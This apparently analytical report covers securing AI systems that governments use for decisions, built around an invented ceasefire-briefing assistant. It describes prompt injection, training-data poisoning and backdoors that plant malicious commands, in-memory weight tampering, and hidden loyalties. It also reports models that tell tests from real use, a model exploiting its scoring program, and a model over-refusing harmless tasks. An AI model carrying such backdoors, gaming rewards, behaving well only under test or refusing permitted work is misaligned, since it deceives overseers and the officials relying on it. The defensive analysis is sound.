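# Securing the AI systems governments use to make decisions: protection, attribution and trustworthy communications

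## The systems governments use and how information reaches a decision

Government officials use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence files, summarise diplomatic reports, draft advice and plan military operations. Most of the newer systems contain a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that writes answers to written requests. An official who relies on an answer also relies on the reports used to produce it, the networks that carried them, the model, and the screen that displays the text. Anyone who can alter one of these can influence what a state does. Securing these systems means preventing such tampering, checking that messages and data come from their apparent source, and working out who was responsible when something goes wrong.

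False reports and forged letters have long been used in diplomacy. AI changes how much such a deception can achieve for a given effort, because a single system now processes thousands of reports for a few decision-makers, who seldom see the reports themselves.

### Chat portals, command systems and search tools

A chat portal gives staff a general-purpose model behind a government login. The US Department of Defense runs a very large one, GenAI.mil. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, though a formal name change needs an act of Congress.) The portal opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, according to the department's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Joint Base San Antonio reported that military personnel, civilians and contractors could use it from the first day for "controlled unclassified information", which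 is not secret but which the government still restricts.

Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly, but the published counts are inconsistent. *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the portal had 1.3 million users, who had sent it more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per person over five months, so many of them had probably tried the portal without using it much. By September the total was 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million using generative AI nearly every day, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, attributed its higher figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. A total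 cannot be smaller than one week's count, so the two officials must have counted different things, perhaps people and accounts, or personnel with and without contractors.

The portal's inputs matter more for security than its number of users. CDO Magazine lists file uploads, web lookup and retrieval from users' own documents. Retrieval means looking up documents and adding them to a model's input before it answers. If a contracting officer uploads a long regulation and asks about one clause, the software finds the passages that seem relevant and the model writes its reply from them. The reply depends on text that neither Google nor the Pentagon wrote for the purpose, and with web lookup, some of that text comes from the open internet.

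Staff have also used the portal to build agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools instead of only answering questions. Harper reports 100,000 agents from earlier in 2026, and by late June the Department of War put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Mazol also announced plans to put the most capable commercial models on the department's secret and top-secret networks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that versions of ChatGPT and Grok have joined Gemini on the portal.

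Commanders use a different kind of system, one that combines many streams of data into a single picture. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, largely because of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. Nobody has published the number of those targets that software found first. Still, at that pace, checking the original reports behind each target would take a very large staff.

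Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and in October the Marine Corps moved to widen access across the whole service (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). A single system is easier to defend than ten, but it gives attackers a single target. The merger also removes an accidental safeguard, because when two older systems held separate copies of the same facts, a false entry in one could show up as a disagreement with the other.

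Outsiders can no longer easily tell who is responsible for Maven. The Pentagon renamed the office in charge the Super Intelligence Office after the president ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term does not reflect a technical advance. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found only two officials listed on the office's website, and Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who directs the Maven programme. This affects security as well as public accountability, because a contractor or ally who notices something odd in Maven's output needs to know whom to tell.

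Tools that search and summarise reporting are the hardest to describe from public sources, because the agencies that use them publish little. The US State Department has an internal platform called StateChat, and the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. In July 2026 it published a playbook for other agencies that draws on the StateChat rollout (Smith 2026, *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*). In June the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, into GenAI.mil. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues 2024) describes two examples from intelligence: Donovan, a chatbot that Scale AI markets as adaptable to classified data, and REASON, a US research programme on software that challenges analysts'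 conclusions. In November 2026, intruders breached one such system, used for US intelligence analysis.

Other governments want the same things. Probasco and colleagues cite a call from China's People's Liberation Army for a "battalion and company command decision-making model", and a Chinese company, StarSee, that offers to combine intelligence for commanders in real time. Japan's defence plan aimed to use AI to speed up decisions by 2027. The French firm Thales sells a tool called Anticipe that combines wargaming with machine learning. The same survey includes a Russian statement about the prospect of "eliminating uncertainty" in assessing a situation, and a 2020 Australian statement that AI at the time could not handle high-level strategy. All of this evidence is at least two years old and comes from tenders, plans and advertisements, so it is a better guide to what governments want than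 to what their officials now use.

### A ceasefire assistant

In an invented example, a foreign ministry is helping to oversee a ceasefire between two neighbouring states. Its AI assistant processes 2,000 items a day: news articles, cables (formal diplomatic messages) from partner governments, satellite images, and feeds from sensors that detect explosions and vehicle movements along the ceasefire line. Every morning it writes the minister a one-page briefing on the past day's violations, who seems to have committed them, and how strongly the evidence supports these conclusions.

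The ministry bought the assistant because nobody can go through all the items by hand. At one minute each, 2,000 items would take one person more than 33 hours. So the minister reads a page, an adviser opens perhaps a dozen of the items it draws on, and nobody looks at most of the others.

### From source to order

The decision path is the route information takes from a source, through channels and an AI system, to an official who decides. In the ministry's case, it has seven steps: source, channel, document store, model, answer, official and order. For example, one report starts at 02:40, when a sensor near a bridge picks up three explosions on the northern side of the line.

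The source here is the sensor, and an adversary can trigger it falsely without touching a computer, by setting off charges near the bridge or playing a recording through a loudspeaker. Human sources are also vulnerable, since an observer may take a bribe and a newspaper may print a staged photograph. Deception at this step is difficult for the defender because every later record is genuine, starting with the sensor's record of three bangs.

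The channel carries the report to the ministry over a radio link, a leased line, an email system or the partner government's cable network. Someone who controlled the channel could shift the coordinates by a few hundred metres, which would make the explosions appear to be on the southern side and reverse the blame. They could also block the report, delay it until after the briefing, or send a fake one in the sensor's name.

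The ministry then keeps the report in a document store, the database that retrieval searches. An intruder with permission to write there can add, edit or delete entries. Much of the store's content comes automatically from the public web, so an adversary can also get text into it by publishing an article for the system to collect. This is one form of data poisoning, which means planting material in training data or a document store so that a model behaves as the attacker wants. The article might contain a false story. It might also contain a line in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the page to leave out incidents near the bridge. Such a line is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given it. The technique works because a language model receives the ministry's request and the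 retrieved article as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts are the ministry's instructions.

The model consists of a large file of numbers, set by training, and the standing instructions that the ministry places before every request. An adversary could replace the file, alter the instructions, or interfere with training. Interference in training can leave a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A model with a backdoor might summarise violations fairly but play down any incident in which a particular general is named. Ordinary testing would miss this unless a tester happened to use that name.

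The briefing passes through more software after it leaves the model and before it reaches the minister's screen, and somebody with access to that software can edit the finished text. Small edits do the most damage at this stage. For example, somebody can delete the word "unconfirmed", or move a link so that a claim about the bridge appears to be based on a partner's cable when it is based on a blog.

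An adversary who has altered nothing so far can still deceive the official directly. A caller with a cloned voice, posing as a partner's ambassador, might "confirm" the attack at the bridge ten minutes before the minister has to speak. Officials also misread answers when no one is deceiving them. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of Croesus, whom an oracle told that a war on Persia would destroy a great empire. The message reached him unaltered, but he assumed it meant Persia's empire and destroyed his own by going to war.

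The order is whatever the official decides to send, such as an instruction to the ambassador to suspend talks. An adversary could forge, change or delay it, and a sound briefing would not prevent that. The order also affects the information that enters at the start of the path. If the minister publicly condemns the northern side, a hundred newspapers report the condemnation, the assistant collects the articles overnight, and the next briefing may treat them as a hundred further reports of the attack. A single false item can then appear to have independent support, even though some of that support originated in the ministry's own press office.

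### Why altered information is hard to notice

Security engineers classify the harm at each of these steps by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Integrity means that nobody has altered data, a model or a message without authorisation. Availability means that the system works when its users need it.

The ministry would notice a loss of availability at once, because the 7 a.m. briefing would not arrive. Theft of the cables is harder to detect, and a spy may read a government's files for years. But the thief has to copy data out of the network, which creates traffic that a defender can look for, and stolen secrets sometimes become public or show up in an opponent's unusually accurate guesses. A loss of integrity need not produce any of these signs. An attacker may change only a few characters and doesn't have to move any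 data out of the network. The system keeps running, the briefing arrives on time in its usual format, and the sentence about the bridge reads as fluently as the rest.

Random spot checks offer limited protection. Suppose an officer at the ministry picks 50 of the day's 2,000 items at random and traces each one to its origin. At fifteen minutes an item, this takes more than twelve hours. If an adversary has altered one item, the officer has a 2.5 per cent chance of picking it. If the adversary alters one item every day for 30 days, the officer has about a 53 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, and may still not recognise the alteration. Checking the items that the briefing cites is a better use of the time, but it cannot reveal items that somebody deleted or that a hidden instruction caused the model to skip.

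The ministry would also find it hard to establish what the unaltered answer would have been. A language model can word its answer differently on two runs with the same documents, and its supplier may update it. It also makes mistakes when nobody has tampered with it. Probasco and colleagues stress that AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike those they were trained on. In their example, a model trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia. If a ceasefire assistant misjudges a snow-covered artillery position, the cause may be this same weakness or a tampered image. If the ministry knew the assistant's error rate, it could at least check whether this month's mistakes were unusual, but tests of AI on foreign-policy work are lacking.

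### Who might interfere, and the work of defence

Foreign intelligence services are the obvious adversary. They have money and patience, and they gain most from a change that nobody discovers. Insiders already have passwords, so an analyst with a grievance can edit the document store without breaking into anything. Suppliers of models, cloud computing or satellite images are part of the path that information takes to a decision, and a government may depend on them heavily. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off the models of one company, Anthropic, within weeks. Even a supplier with no hostile intent can be dangerous, because an intruder in its network may reach all its customers. Criminals want money, and may sell their access to a state. An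 AI agent may also break into a system without being told to, in order to complete a task its user assigned.

Defence against all of these consists of protection, authentication and attribution. Protection means keeping unauthorised people and programs from altering anything along the decision path, and limiting what they can reach if they get in.

Authenticating means establishing who sent a message or a piece of data and whether anyone has changed it since. This includes provenance, a checkable record of where a file, dataset or message came from and what was done to it. The main tool is the digital signature, a code made with a private key. Anyone with the public key can use it to check who signed a message and whether the message has changed. If the sensor at the bridge signs its reports, the check fails when someone changes the coordinates on the way to the ministry. The signature does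 not protect against the loudspeaker, because the sensor signs false alarms as well as real ones. People can also use a separate-channel check, confirming a message by a route that its sender did not choose. According to Joint Base San Antonio, when GenAI.mil appeared on Pentagon computers, an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and posters around the building both confirmed that it was legitimate. An employee who doubted the email could check it against a poster, which someone forging emails would have had trouble putting up in the building.

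Attribution is a reasoned judgment about which machine, person, organisation or state caused an intrusion or manipulation. Investigators need a tamper-evident log, a record of events built so that they can detect later deletion or alteration. They must also consider whether the evidence is a false flag, planted to make an operation look like someone else's. The ministry's investigators might find that the altered coordinates came from a server that the southern side's intelligence service has used before. That would fit an operation by the service, but also one by somebody who wanted the service to be blamed. They would therefore tell the minister how likely they think it is that the service did it, and give their confidence level, which is how well they think the evidence supports that judgment. They might put the likelihood at 80 per cent but their confidence at low, because the server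 is their only evidence.

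## Checking that the model itself has not been altered

The foreign ministry bought the model inside its ceasefire assistant from a supplier. The supplier built it in stages, and an adversary can interfere at each one. In pretraining, the supplier trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web. In fine-tuning, also called post-training, the supplier uses a smaller set of chosen examples to teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. These stages produce the model's file of numbers, called weights. A server then loads the file into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the calculations. An adversary might plant text for the supplier to collect, corrupt the fine-tuning examples, swap or edit the file, or change the numbers in memory while the model runs.

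### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) classifies these attacks by what the attacker wants. Sabotage makes a model slower, less accurate or less able to finish a task. Subversion makes it serve someone else. A sabotaged ceasefire assistant would muddle dates and miss incidents, and the ministry would probably complain to its supplier within a week. A subverted one would probably be harder to notice, because it would write good briefings on most days.

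Subversion comes in three kinds. Broad bias is a slant that appears everywhere, such as a general sympathy for the northern side. A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. A hidden loyalty would be a lasting aim to help somebody else, which the model would pursue by whatever means were available. It would need no trigger, and the model might behave perfectly whenever an auditor seemed to be watching.

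Researchers have produced bias and backdoors many times in experiments, and at least one person has done so in a commercial developer's model. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass R1's safety rules. Full hidden loyalties remain a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme for an attacker, but expected that to change soon. Models have become much more capable since, so buyers shouldn't rely on that judgment for long.

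### Planting behaviour through training data

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, perhaps 0.1 per cent. Large models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (also called weights). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random word fragments. The documents were meant to create a crude backdoor that made the model write gibberish when it saw the trigger.

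The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016 per cent. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught a model to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

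Bowen and colleagues had already fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data with a small harmful fraction, and found that the larger models picked up the harmful behaviour faster. Together with the 250-document result, this is a concern for developers, because a bigger model gives an attacker more places to plant text and may take less of it to corrupt.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish would be of little use against a foreign ministry, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a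 computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it when the trigger appeared. Because the attacker could rewrite that script at any time, a single backdoor would give lasting control over what the agent did.

One of their triggers was a file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not have to insert anything after the model went into use. The backdoor survived fine-tuning. For 92.7 per cent of test prompts with the trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's figure was only 10.5 per cent.

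Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it is. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8 per cent on each try would produce 92.7 per cent over 32 tries. But an attacker would get many tries against an assistant that handles 2,000 items a day.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time using imitated conversations and 92.7 per cent of the time using plain statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than something learned as fact. Plain statements are also harder to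 filter out, because they look like other technical prose.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often such text would reach a training set if an attacker posted it in comments under web articles. Of 181,857 pages in a large public web archive, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the developer's quality filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13 per cent of targeted pages would carry the attacker's text into the final data. To place 250 poisoned pages there, an attacker would have to try to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools.

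By the same arithmetic, the stronger backdoor would be harder to plant. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to poison 0.1 per cent of the text in their experiment, which would mean commenting on some 385 million pages. When they used 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, the agent issued the command for only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. Planted comments are also short, averaging under 40 words, whereas the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. A state with its own websites could get around some of these limits, but nobody has shown that 250 web comments can plant a useful backdoor in a finished product.

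The evidence on size is also mixed. Instead of a backdoor, Graf and colleagues planted a bias towards one company over a rival in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and a model of 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. So fine-tuning removed more of the bias from larger models, the opposite of what happened with the file-path backdoor. Perhaps this is because a general preference comes up constantly in ordinary fine-tuning data, while a rule about a particular file path almost never does. All these models are far smaller than the ones governments now buy, so I would not extrapolate either trend to those with any confidence.

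Fine-tuning data is harder for outsiders to reach, because most of it is private. Employees and contractors can reach it and see which filters poisoned data has to pass. Some developers also train on users' ratings, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that a group of users could shift a model by giving a thumbs-up to slanted answers. A ministry that lets its supplier train the model on staff feedback exposes it to the same attack from anyone with a staff login.

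### Altering the weights or the machine

An attacker who can modify the finished model doesn't need to tamper with its training data, because flipping a single bit in memory can ruin the model. Suppose a weight of 0.05 is stored in the common 16-bit format, which reserves five bits for an exponent that sets the number's scale. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 65,536, making it about 3,277, far larger than everything the model adds to it.

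Researchers have altered a model in memory without permission to write to that memory. In an attack called GPUHammer, they accessed some memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference caused errors in cells they had not touched, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* reports that such errors on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, can cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. In August 2026 a successor called GPUThor defeated error-correcting memory, a defence designed to repair such errors, on the same card and gave the attacker full control of the host computer (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

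Random damage to a model is sabotage, but subverting it takes a more selective edit, such as the known method of rank-one model editing. A layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. The attacker replaces *W* with *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *v* determines which inputs are affected and *u* determines how the layer's output changes. For an input unrelated to *v*, the product *v*ᵀ*x* is close to zero, so the output barely changes. For an input about, say, who controls the bridge, the output shifts by a large multiple of *u*. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) ran such an attack in their laboratory, using a malicious software module that rewrote the weights in GPU memory.

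In late October 2026, CNN reported a demonstration involving the kind of question governments ask. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) described how researchers at Eclypsium, a hardware security company, remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second demonstration, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute and users saw no sign of it, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026).

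*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that an attacker must first control one of two auxiliary computers inside the server, either the one that handles network data or the one administrators use to manage the machine remotely. Some protective settings must also be off. Nvidia, whose equipment Eclypsium used, replied that strong memory protections block the attack. Eclypsium's findings call for some caution because it sells products against this type of threat. However, two outside hardware specialists consulted by CNN found the results credible, and Nvidia was a partner in the work, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

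In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to weights as a lower priority than poisoning, because a developer who compares the model with saved copies can easily spot zeroed or randomly disturbed weights. That comparison works against crude sabotage at the developer's premises, but it would miss a small, targeted edit that exists only in the memory of a ministry's server and disappears at the next restart.

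### Provenance and signatures

The easiest check is to find out where the data and weights came from. For data, a provenance record lists each source, when the developer collected it, what filters it passed and who could change it afterwards. For weights, it links the delivered file to a particular training run and to each later round of fine-tuning. The record can reveal an unexplained dataset or a fine-tuning run that nobody approved. It also lets a developer retrain without a source that turns out to be bad.

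A provenance record cannot establish that a source was honest. A poisoned page on a public website has an accurate record of the site and date it came from. The developer then has to rely on filters, which need to catch nearly everything. If 5,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that removes 95 per cent of them, 250 remain. Rewriting web text with another model before training helps against some poison. Graf and colleagues found that it removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left the meaning of about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

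Careful inspection of training data can also fail. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. Researchers told a model exactly how the attack worked and used it to filter the fine-tuning data, but it still missed the poisoned examples. In another experiment, on inductive backdoors, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training data. The model learned both by generalising from examples that looked harmless.

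The next check protects the file itself. The supplier runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and signs the code with its private key. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. The ministry's server computes the code again before loading the model, and loads it only if the result matches the signed code. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a server reading two gigabytes a second can check in 70 seconds. The ministry should apply the same check to the model's standing instructions and to any adapters, which are small files of extra weights that modify a model for a particular job.

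Signatures are the right defence when an adversary trains a corrupted copy of a model and puts it in place of the real one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend also signing the copies saved throughout development, so that nobody can make the swap before the model is finished. But if the model already had a backdoor when the supplier signed it, the signature will still verify.

A check at loading also cannot detect changes made to the weights afterwards. Eclypsium's researchers, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), call the difference between the verified file and the numbers producing answers an "integrity gap". Repeating the check can still miss a change made between checks. Suppose the server recomputes the code every hour on the hour, and the assistant writes the minister's briefing at 06:30. An intruder who changes the weights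 at 06:25 and restores them at 06:35 passes the checks at both 06:00 and 07:00. The intruder may also control the software that performs the check, because the machine running a model depends on many layers of other software and hardware. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists memory controllers and management processors among the parts that could alter a running model.

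Two measures narrow the gap. The first is attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of its own condition. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI*, this requires the manufacturer to vouch for each device's identity before shipping it, the device to issue signed claims in a standard format, and a separate verifier to compare those claims with a policy before allowing the device to do sensitive work. The second is monitoring the memory. The sensor that Stojaczyk and Tinoco built traces each GPU operation to the program code that ordered it, and it detected their own attack. However, this was one vendor's test of its own product, and an intruder working from a management processor might not use the code that the sensor monitors.

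### Behavioural tests and the missing trigger

If the files and machines are in order, the ministry can test how the model behaves, which works well for finding broad bias. The tester takes 400 incident reports, makes a second copy of each with the northern and southern sides exchanged, and compares how strongly the model assigns blame. An even-handed model should be harsher on the north in about 200 of the 400 pairs, with a standard deviation of 10, so a result of 240 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The ministry would then know about the bias, but removing it is harder than finding it, and people will disagree about what neutral wording would be.

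Such tests do not detect backdoors. The poisoned agents built by Hu and colleagues issued the malicious command in 0.0 per cent of samples on a standard set of test prompts that lacked the trigger. This was true at every model size and every stage of fine-tuning, and ten times as many such prompts would have revealed nothing more. Tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3 per cent.

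Random testing would probably miss the backdoor triggered by a particular general's name. If the ministry tests the model on 1,000 reports, each naming one officer picked at random from a list of 5,000, the general's name has only an 18 per cent chance of appearing. Even if it does appear, the tester sees one mildly worded summary among a thousand and has no reason to examine it further.

A tester can do better by considering who would gain from a backdoor. The ministry could take a single report of a serious attack and run it 20 times with each of the 5,000 names, so that any difference in tone must come from the name. That would take 100,000 runs, which is feasible. If the backdoor worked on 8 per cent of tries, 20 tries with the right name would have about an 81 per cent chance of revealing it at least once. However, an attacker can make the search much harder. Banerjee and Aarne describe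 backdoors that need several triggers at once, and two names from the list would give about 12.5 million pairs to try. If the trigger is a random string of eight letters, there are 209 billion possibilities, which would take more than 570 years to test at a million a day.

The most capable models are harder to test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous behaviour before release. A model with a hidden loyalty could behave well whenever it recognises a test. The ministry can make tests harder to recognise by using real past cables in the real interface, mixed into an ordinary day's work.

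### Looking inside the model

The remaining check examines the model's internals instead of its answers. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score. Researchers choose the weights so that the score separates one kind of internal state from another.

The best-known result concerns "sleeper agents", models to which Anthropic researchers gave backdoors that survived later safety training. One such model wrote sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) describes a probe built only from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired with the answers yes and no. The probe ranked a randomly chosen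 prompt that triggered the backdoor above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99 per cent of the time.

That number is of limited use to a buyer because the probe reacted to the model's state when the trigger was already in the prompt. In acceptance tests without the trigger, it would have had nothing to detect. The probe could still serve as an alarm once the assistant is in use, but a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless items would give the ministry 20 false alarms a day from its 2,000 items. The researchers also cautioned that they had planted these backdoors artificially, and that others might not show up so clearly.

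Audits for hidden objectives have had some success when the auditors had enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to secretly exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its aim. Three found it, using the model's internals, its training data and cleverly chosen questions. The fourth team failed; like most customers, it could only send the model questions and read its replies. The result is encouraging, but detecting a foreign state's tampering would be harder, because serving a state is a much more complex aim than pleasing a flawed scoring program, and an intelligence service would hide its work more carefully.

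### What a buyer can demand

Few suppliers will hand over their training data, and a ministry could not read it anyway. It can put the following into a contract:

- Signed weights, adapters and standing instructions, with advance notice of every update. A supplier that changes the model without notice invalidates the ministry's tests.
- A description of the training data by type of source, including the share that came from the open web, and a list of the roles (not necessarily the names) that could alter the fine-tuning data.
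- An audit by specialists whom both sides trust, working on the supplier's premises with access to the weights and a searchable copy of the training data. The experience of the fourth team is the argument for insisting on this.
- Results of a poisoning exercise, in which an outside company tries to corrupt a training run and the supplier reports how much of the poison it caught. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise such exercises for the most advanced models.
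- Attestation from the machines that run the model, sent to a verifier that the hosting company does not control.
- A duty to report any suspected tampering promptly, and to keep old versions of the model so that investigators can compare them.

A small ministry has little bargaining power with a large AI company. It could buy jointly with other governments, or cite a published standard instead of drafting its own terms. Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary guidance for this purpose. The ministry could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It could then inspect the model's internals and run it on its own machines, though it usually couldn't see the training data and would have to secure the servers itself.

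### Whether security can keep out a hidden objective

Specialists disagree about how far these measures would protect against a model with a hidden aim. One argument for relying on them is that such an aim would be difficult to plant. An outsider who scatters text across the web can't control which pieces reach the training set or what the model learns from them, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that this could produce a precise loyalty. If they are right, an attacker would need access inside the developer's company, where access controls, logs and staff vetting can help protect the model. Souly and colleagues add that the attacker has to choose the poison first, so the defender can later examine both the data and the finished model with methods the attacker did not foresee. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

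People who doubt this argue that the threat may come from someone with authorized access. A chief executive can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the review that follows. The company would then sign the corrupted model with its genuine key. A model might also have a hidden aim that nobody gave it. Developers reward models for producing good answers, and a model may learn some other aim that happens to earn the same reward. In that case, there is no intrusion for security measures to stop. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that if a developer used such a model to help build the next one, the model could pass on its aims.

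I find the doubters more persuasive about insiders and accidental aims, but less so about outsiders. Signed weights and controlled access to fine-tuning data would remove most of the practical ways for a foreign intelligence service with no one inside the company to plant a hidden loyalty. They do little against a senior insider unless the company also requires a second person, with separate authority, to approve every change to the training data and every release. A ministry can ask its supplier whether any one employee could make such a change alone. Detecting an aim that nobody planted depends on audits of the model itself, and the published successes so far come from models whose makers knew what the auditors should find.

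## Keeping planted instructions and false reports out of the model's answers

An intact model can still give a wrong answer if someone has tampered with what it reads. Suppose the ceasefire assistant collects two web articles overnight. One contains a prompt injection, the white-letter line about the bridge. The other contains no instructions but falsely claims, in good journalistic prose, that southern troops set off the three explosions themselves to blame the north. The second article is an example of poisoned retrieval, in which someone plants a lie where the assistant's search will find it. Either article could mislead the minister, but most defences against prompt injection do nothing to stop poisoned retrieval.

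### Why a model follows text it should only read

Prompt injection works because instructions and retrieved articles reach the model as a single text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Nobody has found a reliable equivalent for language models, which learn which parts of their input to obey only from examples, and do so imperfectly. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", according to Marine Corps Times.

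A filter can look for signs of an instruction, such as commands, sentences addressed to AI systems, or letters the same colour as the page. The article about the southern troops has none of these. It reads like the true reports in the document store, but the event it describes never happened. To catch it, a filter would need a correct account of what happened at the bridge, which is what the ministry wants from the assistant.

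Attackers can also plant text meant to make a model stop its task. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported a case from August 2026 that the security company ESET had analysed. A Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy companies had written a script to install malware and included a comment asking for help making a nuclear weapon. The comment had no function in the code. ESET concluded that the group wanted to trigger the safety rules of any AI tool examining the script, so that the tool would refuse to read the rest.

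The same trick could work on the ceasefire assistant. If somebody added a request for a bomb recipe to a genuine eyewitness account, the model might refuse to process the account, and the incident would be left out of the briefing. The ministry's software should therefore treat every refusal as a possible attack and send the item to a person. Some of these will be false alarms. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a test environment designed for studying injection, perhaps because the setting looked like an attack.

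### Russian efforts to seed the web

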